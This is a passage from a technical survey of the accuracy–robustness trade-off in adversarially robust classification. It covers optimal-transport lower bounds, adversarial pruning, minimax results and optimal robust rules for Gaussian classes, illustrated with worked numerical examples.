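Even where a robust Bayes classifier exists, ordinary training may not find it. Suppose the data vary in only a few of many coordinates. Gradient descent never changes its random starting weights on the constant coordinates, because those weights don't affect predictions on the training data. An adversary can perturb those coordinates too, and Suggala and colleagues prove that a small ℓ∞ budget is then enough to fool the resulting rule on at least 95% of inputs. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) proposed another redefinition, and described the existence of the trade-off as still much debated.

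### When simple rules must fail

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, kept the usual definition and attributed the tradeoff to the hypothesis class. In his first construction, each of n coordinates independently equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49, and the adversary has an ℓ∞ budget of 1/2. With n = 40,000, the sum of the coordinates averages 800y with a standard deviation of about 200, so its sign is almost always right. The adversary can shift the sum by 20,000, enough to reverse its sign. But it cannot change the sign of any single coordinate, so rounding each coordinate to the nearer of −1 and +1 before summing recovers the original input.

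| Rule | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of one coordinate | 51% | 51% |
| Sign of the sum of three coordinates | 51.5% | 13.3% |
| Sign of the sum of all 40,000 | over 99.99% | almost 0% |
| Round each coordinate, then sum | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The sum of three coordinates withstands the attack only when all three match the label, which happens with probability 0.51³. Nakkiran proves that every linear rule has a robust risk above some fixed positive level, however large n is. For linear rules whose weights are all 0 or 1, he also proves that

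robust risk + (standard risk)^γ ≥ 1

for some constant γ that does not depend on n. As the standard risk of such a rule approaches zero, its robust risk must approach 1. The full sum does withstand random noise of the same maximum size.

This construction and the Tsipras model both combine many weak features, and they lead to opposite conclusions only because they allow different kinds of perturbation. In this construction, a perturbed coordinate can take a value that never occurs in clean data, such as 0.5, and a flexible rule can correct it. In the Tsipras model, perturbed inputs have the same weak features as clean inputs from the other class, so they contain no such values to correct.

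Rounding adds little complexity to a linear rule, but Nakkiran's second construction shows that the gap can be much larger. The input contains n random bits z and an extra coordinate εg(z), where g is a function with values 0 and 1 that is very hard to compute. The label is g(z). A classifier that reads the extra coordinate makes no errors, but an adversary with budget ε can erase that coordinate, so a robust classifier has to compute g from the bits. Such a classifier exists, but for a suitable g, every classifier that runs in less than exponential time has a robust risk close to 1/2.

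These constructions prove that a lack of complexity can cause the trade-off, but they do not show that it does so for images. Nakkiran concedes that a function as hard as g is "unlikely to appear in Nature". He also assumes that robust and accurate image classifiers exist, since people appear to be both robust and accurate. Tsipras and colleagues had already questioned that assumption because people are less accurate than machine learning models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people ignore.

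### How far apart the classes are in image datasets

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label, using the ℓ∞ norm on pixel values between 0 and 1. If every such distance exceeds 2ε, no point lies within ε of two images from different classes. They used four datasets, including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet photographs into broad animal classes.

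| Dataset | Usual budget ε | 2ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. All the distances exceed 2ε, though SVHN's does so by much less than the others.

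Yang and colleagues then prove that separated classes always permit a robust and accurate rule. Suppose that every positive input is at least 2r from every negative one, and define

f(x) = (distance from x to the negative class − distance from x to the positive class) / 2r

At a positive input the first distance is at least 2r and the second is zero, so f(x) is at least 1. Moving the input by less than r changes each distance by less than r, so f changes by less than 1 and stays positive. The same argument works for negative inputs. Classifying by the sign of f therefore produces no errors, even against an adversary whose budget is below r. For CIFAR-10 the measured distances give r = 0.106, more than three times the usual budget.

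This theorem does not apply to the Tsipras model because the model's classes are not separated. Normal variables can take any value, so inputs from the two classes can be arbitrarily close. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic".

That conclusion requires the whole distribution to be separated, but Yang and colleagues measured only samples. In the Tsipras model with 10,000 weak features, two inputs from opposite classes almost always differ by more than 1 in at least one feature, far more than twice the budget of 0.06. A dataset drawn from that model would look well separated even though no classifier can be both robust and highly accurate. Yang and colleagues' control experiment also supports this objection. When they assigned labels at random, the smallest distance between training images with different labels was still 0.231 on MNIST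 and 0.125 on CIFAR-10. Both figures exceed 2ε, yet no rule can predict random labels on new images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not establish perfect accuracy and robustness over the distribution, but argue that close pairs must be rare because none appeared in the test sets.

They also checked whether ordinary network designs could represent a suitable rule by training them on the test images as well. On CIFAR-10, one network reached 100.00% standard accuracy and 99.99% accuracy under attack. This shows that a network can fit those images robustly, but not that it would classify new ones robustly.

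A network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 resisted attack on about 93% of training images but only 44% of test images. Yang and colleagues took this gap as evidence against the training methods of the time. They tried dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting. On SVHN, dropout raised the standard accuracy of one version of Zhang and colleagues' method from 91.85% to 94.10% and its robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. On CIFAR-10, dropout left the robust accuracy of plain adversarial training almost unchanged, at about 43%.

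Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) weakened the inference from separation in a different way in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*. They proved that a network with about Nd weights, up to logarithmic factors, can robustly classify N separated training examples in d dimensions, but that low robust risk on new data can require a number of weights exponential in d, even when a linear rule separates the two classes. This is a worst-case result over distributions, so it does not establish whether photographs require that many weights. But it means that the function Yang and colleagues constructed could exist even if no network of practical size could match its robust accuracy.

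### Distribution, hypothesis class or training

By 2020 researchers had examples in which robustness reduced accuracy because of the data distribution, the hypothesis class or the training method. They could not tell how much each contributed to the loss on real images. No method can recover accuracy lost because of the distribution at the same perturbation budget. A richer hypothesis class could recover accuracy lost because the class is too simple, and better algorithms or more data might recover accuracy lost because of the training method.

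Later work answered the question for some known distributions. For two Gaussian classes and an ℓ2 adversary, Dobriban and colleagues found no trade-off when the classes are equally common and an unavoidable one otherwise. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) bounded how far the optimal robust boundary can move from the Bayes boundary when every decision rule is allowed. The question remains open for trained image classifiers, and *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still lists the conflict Tsipras and colleagues described as one of several explanations for why adversarial training lowers accuracy.

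## The lowest error any classifier can reach under a budget, 2019 to 2026

Some error under attack is unavoidable, whatever the hypothesis class or training method. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) derives a formula for the lowest robust risk any classifier can reach on a given distribution. *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) gives a simpler proof of the formula.

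The formula is based on conflicts between examples. Suppose a positive example and a negative example lie at most 2ε apart. Their midpoint is within ε of both, so the adversary can move either example there. A classifier has to output one label at that point, so it makes a robust error on at least one of the two examples.

### Counting conflicts

Suppose a dataset has positive examples at 2, 3 and 6 on a line and negative examples at 0, 1.5 and 5. With a budget of 0.5, two examples of opposite class conflict if they are at most 1 apart. Here 2 conflicts with 1.5, and 6 conflicts with 5. These pairs share no examples, so every classifier misclassifies at least two of the six examples under perturbation, and its robust risk on this dataset is at least 1/3.

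The rule that outputs −1 below 1 and +1 above it loses exactly two examples. It misclassifies the negatives at 1.5 and 5, but the other four examples are all at least 1 from the boundary, so the adversary cannot push them across. A rule with no standard errors loses at least three examples, because it has to change its output between 1.5 and 2, which puts both of those examples within the adversary's reach, and again between 5 and 6, which puts at least one of those within reach.

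The number of unavoidable errors is the size of the largest matching, meaning the largest set of conflicting pairs in which no example appears twice. Counting every conflict would overstate the error when one example conflicts with several others. The König–Egerváry theorem from graph theory implies that the matching's size equals the smallest number of examples one must remove to eliminate every conflict. The remaining examples of opposite class are all more than 2ε apart, so some rule classifies all of them robustly, which makes the lower bound exact.

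| Budget ε | Conflicting pairs | Largest matching | Lowest robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 to just under 0.5 | 2 with 1.5 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 0.5 to just under 0.75 | the above, and 6 with 5 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 0.75 to just under 1 | the above, and 3 with 1.5 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 1 | the above, 2 with 0, and 3 with 5 | 3 | 1/2 |

The new conflict at a budget of 0.75 does not raise the minimum error, because the example at 1.5 already belongs to another conflicting pair. At a budget of 1, the adversary can pair every positive example with a different negative one and move both to the same point, so no rule has a lower error than the best constant output.

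### The optimal transport formula

A continuous distribution has no individual examples to match, so portions of probability mass are matched instead. A coupling of the two classes is a joint distribution of pairs (x, x′) in which x follows the distribution of the positive class and x′ follows that of the negative class. It pairs all the mass of one class with all the mass of the other. Optimal transport is the study of couplings that minimize the expected cost, given a cost of pairing each x with each x′.

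Here a pair costs 0 if its members are at most 2ε apart and 1 if they are farther apart. Let D be the lowest total cost of any coupling, which is the smallest share of mass that a coupling can leave in pairs more than 2ε apart. For two equally common classes,

lowest robust risk = ½(1 − D)

One half of the proof repeats the argument about conflicts. For any coupling, a classifier can be robustly right on at most one member of each close pair, but possibly on both members of each distant pair. Its robust accuracies on the positives and the negatives therefore add up to at most 1 plus the share of distant pairs. Averaging over the two classes gives a robust risk of at least ½(1 − share of distant pairs), and the coupling with the smallest share of distant pairs gives the strongest bound.

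The other half requires a classifier that attains the bound. Pydi and Jog obtain it from Strassen's theorem, a standard duality result, which gives

D = max over closed sets A of [ P₊(A) − P₋(points within 2ε of A) ]

where P₊ and P₋ are the distributions of the two classes. Take a set A that attains the maximum, and output +1 at every point within ε of A and −1 elsewhere. The adversary cannot push a positive example in A out of the +1 region, and it can push a negative example into that region only if the example starts within 2ε of A. The robust risk is therefore at most ½[1 − P₊(A) + P₋(points within 2ε of A)], which equals ½(1 − D).

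In the six-point example at a budget of 0.5, the best coupling pairs 2 with 1.5, 6 with 5, and 3 with 0. Only the last pair is more than 1 apart, so D = 1/3 and the formula gives ½(1 − 1/3) = 1/3, as before. At ε = 0, D is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set. The formula then gives the risk of the Bayes classifier.

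*The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) extended the result to classes of unequal frequency. Some of the more common class then stays unpaired, and the lowest robust risk is the largest probability mass of one class that a plan can pair with equal mass of the other within 2ε. In Frank's example, a tenth of the inputs are negatives in the middle interval and the budget is 1/8. A plan can shift every negative outwards by 1/4 and pair it with a positive there, because the positives are three times as dense. No classifier can therefore have a robust risk below 0.1, which proves that the constant rule is optimal.

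The formula covers every possible classifier, so it gives only a lower bound for a narrower hypothesis class. That bound can still be exact, as it is for linear rules on two Gaussian classes with the same covariance. Pydi and Jog also derive a rougher bound from the average distance that mass must travel between the classes. If that average is W, the robust risk is at least ½(1 − W/(2ε)), so an average distance of 1 and a budget of 1 imply a robust risk of at least 1/4. In their view, such bounds are often too loose to be useful.

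### Adversarial pruning

The matching also leads to a practical classifier. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2019) proposed adversarial pruning, which removes the fewest training examples needed to separate the classes by 2ε and then trains an ordinary method on the rest. For two classes, the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm finds the largest matching in a graph that joins every pair violating this separation, and the matching shows which examples to remove. This takes time of order m√n for n examples and m such pairs. With three or more classes, finding the smallest set to remove is NP-hard, but a greedy method removes at most twice as many examples as necessary.

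The simplest method to train afterwards is the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each input the label of the closest remaining example. It outputs the sign of the function that Yang and colleagues used in 2020 for separated classes, so it classifies every remaining example correctly under any perturbation within the budget. In the six-point example at a budget of 0.5, removing the negatives at 1.5 and 5 leaves 0 as the only negative and 2 as the nearest positive. This puts the nearest-neighbour boundary at 1, which gives the optimal rule above. Removing the positives at 2 and 6 instead gives a different rule with the same number of errors.

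This guarantee covers the training examples that remain after pruning. For new inputs, Yang and colleagues argue that pruning approximates the optimal robust classifier when the sample represents the distribution well. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) gives conditions under which the pruned classifier converges to the optimal one.

Yang and colleagues tested pruning on nine two-class datasets with features scaled to lie between 0 and 1, using a separation parameter of 0.3 in the ℓ∞ norm. They measured the average perturbation size needed to change the output on correctly classified test inputs. For the nearest-neighbour rule, pruning made this size 1.19 to 4.69 times as large as without a defence, while adversarial training reduced it on eight of the nine datasets. Because the measure excludes misclassified inputs, it does not show how much pruning reduces accuracy.

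### Lower bounds for image datasets in 2019

Bhagoji and colleagues computed the lowest error any classifier can reach under a budget of ε on images from classes 3 and 7 of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. For each dataset, they took 2,000 training images per class and measured the ℓ2 distance between every pair of images from opposite classes. They then matched the images one-to-one across the classes so that as few pairs as possible were more than 2ε apart. They compared the resulting minimum error with the robust risk of adversarially trained networks on the same data.

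| Dataset | Network | Standard accuracy on the two classes | ℓ2 budget after which robust training did not converge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | three-layer convolutional network | 99.9% | 3.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | three-layer convolutional network | 99.9% | 4.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 97% | 1.5 |

Even where training converged, the networks' robust error was above the minimum, and the gap widened as the budget grew, especially on CIFAR-10. The true gap may be larger, because the test attack may have missed some harmful perturbations. Bhagoji and colleagues measured the networks' error and the minimum on the same data, so a shortage of examples cannot explain the gap. The cause must lie in the networks or in how they were trained, and the figures reflect the training methods of 2019.

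Bhagoji and colleagues suspected that training stopped converging because the perturbations brought a large fraction of the data close to the boundary. The data alone do not make this unavoidable on CIFAR-10, where training failed at the smallest budget of the three datasets even though making the two classes indistinguishable takes a much larger budget than on the other two.

The bounds give little information for ℓ∞ budgets. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the minimum error was almost always 0 until the budget reached 0.5. At that budget the adversary can turn any image into uniform grey, so the minimum jumps to 1/2. Pydi and Jog found the same pattern for classes 3 and 5. Their minimum for CIFAR-10 was still 0 at a budget of 40/255, five times the usual budget.

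Like measured distances between classes, a minimum error of 0 on a sample does not show that a perfectly robust classifier exists for the whole distribution. The best rule for a sample can fit chance patterns in it, so the sample minimum is, on average, no higher than the true minimum.

Pydi and Jog tried to reduce this problem by replacing each image with a Gaussian distribution centred on it, as in adding noise to training data. With a standard deviation of half the mean distance between images of the two classes, the lower bound on error for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 3 rose from 0 to 0.25. This bound applies to classifying the noisy images, so it does not prove that a classifier must misclassify 25% of perturbed photographs.

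### The strongest attack as a pair of distributions

Robust risk assumes that the adversary sees the classifier before acting. If the adversary instead had to commit to an attack first and the classifier could adapt to it, the lowest achievable error could be no higher. By the minimax theorem for robust classification, the lowest achievable error is the same in either order.

The ∞-Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest r for which some coupling pairs all their mass at distances of at most r. The adversary can turn each class's distribution into any distribution within ∞-Wasserstein distance ε of it. Pydi and Jog showed in 2019 that, for any fixed classifier, the worst such distributions cause the same risk as the worst perturbation of each input. They also proved that D = 0, which makes the lowest robust risk 1/2, exactly when the two classes are within ∞-Wasserstein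 distance 2ε of each other.

Other Wasserstein distances limit the average movement rather than the largest, so they allow a stronger adversary. Suppose all positives are at 0, negatives are uniform between 0 and 1, the classes are equally common and the budget is 1/4. An adversary who can move each input by at most 1/4 creates conflicts only for negatives below 1/2, so the lowest robust risk is 1/4. An adversary who can move each class by 1/4 on average can move every negative halfway to 0 and spread the positives evenly between 0 and 1/2. The two classes then have the same distribution, so no rule has a risk below 1/2.

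Pydi and Jog proved the minimax theorem in its ∞-Wasserstein form:

min over rules, max over attacks of the error = max over attacks, min over rules of the error

Once the adversary has fixed the two perturbed distributions, the best classifier is the Bayes classifier for them. The lowest robust risk is therefore the highest Bayes risk that the adversary can create by moving each class within its budget. Pydi (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness in Machine Learning*, gives a geometric version for equally common classes. The distributions that the adversary can produce from each class form a ball around it, and D is the shortest total variation distance between the two balls.

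In the six-point example with a budget of 0.5, one optimal attack moves the examples at 1.5 and 2 to 1.75, and those at 5 and 6 to 5.5. Each new location then has one positive and one negative example, so any rule misclassifies at least two of the six examples, even if it knows the attack in advance.

Pydi and Jog also showed that the game has a pure Nash equilibrium, meaning one attack and one deterministic rule where neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) proves the minimax theorem without their assumption that both classes have densities. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) explains that the best attacks also determine whether the optimal rule is essentially unique.

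### When a randomised classifier helps

A randomised classifier picks one of several decision rules at random for each input. The adversary knows each rule's probability but not the outcome of the draw, so it may prepare a perturbation for the wrong rule.

Choosing at random among decision rules does not reduce the lowest achievable error against an adversary limited only by a fixed budget, provided every deterministic rule is available. If the adversary commits to its best attack, no mixture of rules has a lower error than the Bayes classifier for that attack, which is deterministic. By the minimax theorem, an optimal deterministic rule already reaches that error in the worst case.

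Randomising can lower the robust risk when the hypothesis class is limited. Suppose a positive example lies at 0, the budget is 1, and the class contains only two rules, one that outputs +1 below 0.5 and one that outputs +1 above −0.5. The adversary defeats the first by moving the example to 1 and the second by moving it to −1, so each rule alone has a robust risk of 1. If the classifier picks between them with equal probability, either move succeeds only half the time and the risk falls to 1/2. A rule that always outputs +1 would make no error, but it is not in the class. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) gives a similar example and proves that when both sides may randomise, the order of play does not affect the value of the game.

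*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) studies a game that penalises the adversary for perturbing inputs (a regularised adversary) and finds that it has no pure equilibrium. For any deterministic classifier, the paper constructs a better mixture by adding a second rule, the best reply to the optimal attack on the first. Attacks that work on one rule tend to fail on the other. The mixture is also exposed to attacks on the second rule, so the probabilities of using each rule must be chosen carefully. This result does not contradict the pure equilibrium of Pydi and Jog, whose adversary incurs no penalty for perturbations within the budget.

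Pal and Vidal (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, consider a defender who cannot change the classifier but can shift all inputs by a vector of ℓ2 length at most ε. They assume that the decision boundary is flat near each input. The best attack then moves each input the full distance straight towards the boundary. A random choice among the best shifts is an optimal defence, but always using one of them works equally well. On pairs of MNIST digits, with the network's boundary replaced by its linear approximation, this attack reduced mean accuracy from 99.9% to 53.3%, and the defence raised it to 71.2%.

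### Other losses and estimates from samples

The transport formula counts errors, but most networks train on the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln v when the classifier assigns probability v to the correct label. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends the theory to this and other convex losses. For a finite dataset, the extended version is a finite convex optimisation problem whose solution also gives an optimal robust classifier. With many classes, the problem must account for conflicts among groups of three or more. Ignoring the larger groups reduces the computation and still gives a valid, though possibly weaker, lower bound.

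In the six-point example, the extension gives a stronger bound on cross-entropy than counting errors does. At a budget of 0.5, the adversary can merge 2 with 1.5 and 6 with 5. At each merged point, a classifier does best by assigning probability 1/2 to each label, which gives a loss of ln 2 for each of the four examples. The lowest average cross-entropy is therefore 4 ln 2/6, or about 0.46. The error-counting bound of 1/3 also holds for cross-entropy, because −ln v is never less than 1 − v.

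At a budget of 0.75, the adversary can move the points 2, 3 and 1.5 to 2.25, where the best probability to assign to +1 is 2/3. This conflict between labels raises the lowest average cross-entropy to about 0.55, although the lowest robust risk stays at 1/3. In their experiments, García Trillos and García Trillos also obtained tighter bounds for cross-entropy than the error-counting formula gives.

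These calculations give the minimum for a particular sample, but users also need to know how far this estimate may be from the true minimum. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, proved two central limit theorems, which use a bell curve to describe the estimate's random error in large samples. The first centres the curve on the estimate's average over repeated samples, so it measures how much the estimate varies between samples but not how far its average falls below the true minimum. The second adds smoothing and centres the curve on the corresponding population value, so it can support a confidence interval for the smoothed minimum.

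Both theorems require a unique solution to the dual of the transport problem. Kim and Kwon prove uniqueness for two classes that have densities and connected supports, up to an additive constant in one special case. They also bound the number of examples needed to estimate the minimum to a given accuracy.

Their proofs use the regularity of the adversary's cost function for moving an input. A hard budget lacks this regularity because the cost jumps from zero to infinity at distance ε. In the six-point example at a budget of 0.5, moving the positive at 6 to 6.001 removes its conflict with the point at 5 and lowers the minimum error from 1/3 to 1/6.

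## Optimal rules for Gaussian classes, 2019 to 2026

The transport formula gives the lowest robust risk for any two classes, but rarely a short description of the rule that attains it. Gaussian classes are an exception. Suppose positive and negative inputs are normally distributed with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ, which records each coordinate's variance and how the coordinates vary together. If the classes are equally common and there is no adversary, the Bayes classifier is the linear rule with weights Σ⁻¹μ and no constant term. When the coordinates are independent, each weight is the corresponding coordinate of μ divided by that input coordinate's variance.

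For a linear rule with weights w, the quantity y w·x has mean w·μ and standard deviation √(w·Σw), and an adversary can lower it by ε‖w‖∗. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Then

robust risk = Φ( −(w·μ − ε‖w‖∗) / √(w·Σw) )

The best linear rule makes this fraction as large as possible, and Bhagoji and colleagues proved in 2019 that no curved boundary does better.

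### Splitting the mean

Their theorem reduces the search for the best rule to a small convex problem. Write μ = z + r, where z has size at most ε in the adversary's norm, and choose the split that minimises

α = √(r·Σ⁻¹r)

The vector z is the part of μ that the adversary erases, and r is the part that remains. The optimal robust classifier has weights Σ⁻¹r, and its robust risk is Φ(−α).

The proof starts with an attack that subtracts z from every positive input and adds z to every negative one. The two classes are then Gaussian with means r and −r. The best rule for these shifted classes errs with probability Φ(−α), so no rule can have a lower robust risk. The linear rule with w = Σ⁻¹r achieves this bound. At the best split, z is the most damaging perturbation against this rule, so w·z = ε‖w‖∗. (If another perturbation within the budget did more damage, moving z towards it would make α smaller.)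 The numerator in the risk formula is then w·μ − w·z = w·r = α² and the denominator is α, so the robust risk is exactly Φ(−α).

The strongest attack is thus very simple. It moves every input of a class by the same vector, whatever the input.

### When the best rule depends on the budget

With unit variances, independent coordinates and an ℓ2 adversary, the best z points along μ, so r = (1 − ε/‖μ‖2)μ and α falls from ‖μ‖2 to ‖μ‖2 − ε. Because r has the same direction as μ, the Bayes classifier remains optimal at every budget up to ‖μ‖2, where the adversary can make the classes identical. The Bayes classifier also remains optimal for any covariance if the set of allowed perturbations is an ellipsoid with the same shape as the Gaussian's contours.

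When the shapes differ, the adversary can usually do better than shrink μ evenly. Suppose μ = (1, 1), the coordinates have variances 1 and 1/4, and the adversary has an ℓ2 budget of 0.745. The Bayes classifier has weights (1, 4) because the second coordinate is less noisy. The adversary removes 1/3 of the mean in the first coordinate and 2/3 in the second, where a given shift does more damage, so the optimal robust weights are in the ratio 1:2. The Bayes classifier would use the same weights if every coordinate had extra noise of variance 1/2.

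| Rule | Standard risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier, w = (1, 4) | 1.3% | 19.4% |
| Optimal robust classifier, w = (1, 2) | 1.7% | 17.3% |

### Soft-thresholding under an ℓ∞ budget

An ℓ∞ adversary can shrink every coordinate of μ by up to ε at once. If the coordinates are independent with unit variance, the best split moves each coordinate of μ towards zero by ε, or sets it to zero if its absolute value is below ε. This operation is called soft-thresholding. The optimal robust classifier uses the soft-thresholded means as its weights, so it ignores every feature whose mean is at most ε in absolute value.

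Suppose μ has one coordinate equal to 1 and twenty-five equal to 0.2. The small coordinates together carry as much information as the large one, because 25 × 0.2² = 1. The Bayes classifier uses all twenty-six and has a standard risk of Φ(−√2), or 7.9%. With a budget of 0.2, the adversary can lower the classifier's average score from 2 to 2 − 0.2 × 6 = 0.8, which raises the error to 28.6%. The optimal robust classifier for this budget uses only the large coordinate.

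| ℓ∞ budget | Weight on each weak feature, relative to the strong one | Bayes classifier, robust risk | Optimal robust classifier, standard risk | Optimal robust classifier, robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 7.9% | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 16.1% | 8.7% | 15.2% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 28.6% | 15.9% | 21.2% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 61.1% | 15.9% | 27.4% |

The standard risk stops rising at a budget of 0.2 because the rule has no more features to drop. The robust risk keeps rising, but more slowly. Each extra unit of budget lowers α by about 4.2 at first and by 1 once the rule has dropped the weak features.

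Bhagoji and colleagues concluded that useful but fragile features arise from a mismatch between the adversary's norm and the geometry of the data. There would be no reason to drop the weak features here against an ℓ2 adversary. The same mismatch produces such features in the model of Tsipras and colleagues.

### How much accuracy the mismatch costs

*The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban, 2021) gives the exact conditions under which an ℓ∞ adversary causes no trade-off between accuracy and robustness for two equally common Gaussian classes. With independent coordinates, all non-zero coordinates of μ must have the same absolute value, of at least ε. The variances do not matter, since the adversary then removes the same fraction of every mean. With correlated coordinates, the condition also restricts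 the signs of the means and allows smaller means in coordinates that the Bayes classifier ignores. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues consider such symmetry implausible in real data, so they expect some trade-off almost everywhere.

They also prove that, for small budgets, the optimal robust classifier's standard risk exceeds the Bayes risk by at most a constant times ε². In the example with twenty-five weak features, the theorem applies to budgets up to about 0.167. At a budget of 0.1, it limits the increase to 1.8 percentage points, and the actual increase is 0.8. At 0.05, the actual increase is 0.14 percentage points. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues infer that, for small enough budgets, robust classifiers with nearly the best possible accuracy can exist, even though practical training rarely finds them.

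However, the constant can be large. Suppose 10,000 features of 0.01 replace the twenty-five features of 0.2. The Bayes classifier's standard risk is still 7.9%, but a budget of 0.01 cancels all the weak features, and the optimal robust classifier has a standard risk of 15.9%. A budget one twentieth the size causes the same loss of 8 percentage points. In high dimensions, whether a budget is small depends on how the signal is spread over the features as well as on ε.

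### Unequal class sizes

Unequal class sizes create a trade-off even for unit variances and an ℓ2 adversary. Let π be the share of positive inputs and let q = ln((1 − π)/π), which is positive when the positives are the minority. Dobriban and colleagues prove that for ε < ‖μ‖2 an optimal robust classifier outputs

sign( (1 − ε/‖μ‖2) x·μ − q/2 )

Measured along the direction of μ, this rule outputs +1 when the input lies beyond the threshold

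c = q / (2(‖μ‖2 − ε))

As the budget ε grows, the optimal rule's direction stays the same, but its threshold moves further into the minority class's side. The lowest robust risk equals the Bayes risk of a problem with the same class sizes but with class means at distance ‖μ‖2 − ε from the origin.

If ‖μ‖2 = 1 and a fifth of the inputs are positive, then q = ln 4, and a budget of 0.5 raises the threshold from 0.69 to 1.39. The robust rule is the same as the Bayes classifier's rule when negatives outnumber positives by 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1.

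| Threshold | Standard risk | Robust risk | Positives still classified correctly under attack | Negatives still classified correctly under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 (Bayes classifier) | 11.2% | 20.8% | 42.3% | 88.4% |
| 1.00 | 11.8% | 19.2% | 30.9% | 93.3% |
| 1.39 (optimal robust classifier) | 13.7% | 18.6% | 18.8% | 97.0% |
| None (always −1) | 20.0% | 20.0% | 0% | 100% |

Under attack, the Bayes classifier does worse than a rule that always predicts the majority class. The optimal robust classifier does slightly better than that constant rule, but only by misclassifying most of the minority class. Robust risk weights every input equally, so protecting a small additional share of the majority can outweigh losing a large share of the minority. A lower robust risk may therefore not be an improvement when the minority class matters most, as in screening for a rare disease.

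Dobriban and colleagues point out that adding Gaussian noise to the data can reproduce the robust rule if the noise variance is carefully chosen. In this example, noise of variance 1 moves the Bayes threshold from 0.69 to 1.39. Noise of equal variance in every coordinate cannot reproduce the ℓ∞ rule above, because it leaves the relative weights of strong and weak features unchanged.

For ℓ∞ budgets and unequal classes, Dobriban and colleagues proved only that soft-thresholding is optimal among linear rules, except when μ has a single non-zero coordinate. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues state the result for all rules and any covariance. The weights are again Σ⁻¹r, and the constant term is half the logarithm of the ratio of positives to negatives. The argument using an attack that moves each class by a fixed vector also proves this, since it works for any class sizes.

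### Why no curved boundary does better

Dobriban and colleagues prove the ℓ2 case geometrically. They start from an arbitrary rule and construct a linear rule that is at least as good.

The first step uses Gaussian isoperimetry. Among all regions with a given probability under a Gaussian with equal variances, a half-space gains the least probability when expanded to include every point within ε of it. The arbitrary rule outputs −1 on some region, and its robust errors on positives are the positives within ε of that region. The first step replaces this region with a half-space that contains the same share of positives and whose boundary is perpendicular to μ. This keeps the standard errors on positives the same and cannot increase the robust errors. The region where the rule outputs +1 is replaced in the same way, with the share of negatives held fixed.

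The two half-spaces need not share a boundary, but the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result on statistical tests, implies that there is no gap between them. Among all regions with a given probability under the positive class, the half-space on the negative side has the largest probability under the negative class. The new −1 region therefore contains at least as many negatives as the old one, while the new +1 region contains exactly as many as before. Together they cover all the negatives, so the half-spaces meet or overlap. Trimming any overlap produces a single linear rule and can only reduce errors.

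The last step is to choose the threshold c. An adversary who pushes every input by ε towards the boundary has the same effect on a linear rule as moving both class means ε closer to the origin. Without an adversary, Fisher's linear discriminant gives the best threshold for two such Gaussians, and substituting ‖μ‖2 − ε for ‖μ‖2 gives the formula for c.

Dobriban and colleagues also examine whether nearly optimal robust rules must be nearly linear. For one-dimensional data, they show that the robust risk of a rule made up of intervals exceeds the Bayes risk by an amount that grows as the rule's regions depart from half-lines. They read this as evidence that the flexibility of neural networks brings no clear benefit here. The result supports that reading only loosely, because the bound compares robust risk with the Bayes risk without an adversary, which no rule can reach at a positive budget.

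### The frontier between the two risks

The geometric proof gives the whole frontier between standard and robust risk, as well as the optimal rule for one budget. For any rule, it constructs a linear rule, a threshold along μ, with no higher standard risk and no higher robust risk. Varying the threshold therefore traces the frontier.

In the example with a minority share of 0.2, the frontier runs from the Bayes classifier at a threshold of 0.69 to the optimal robust classifier at 1.39. Lowering the threshold below 0.69 or raising it above 1.39 increases both risks. Between those values, reducing one risk increases the other. When the classes are equally common, the frontier is a single point.

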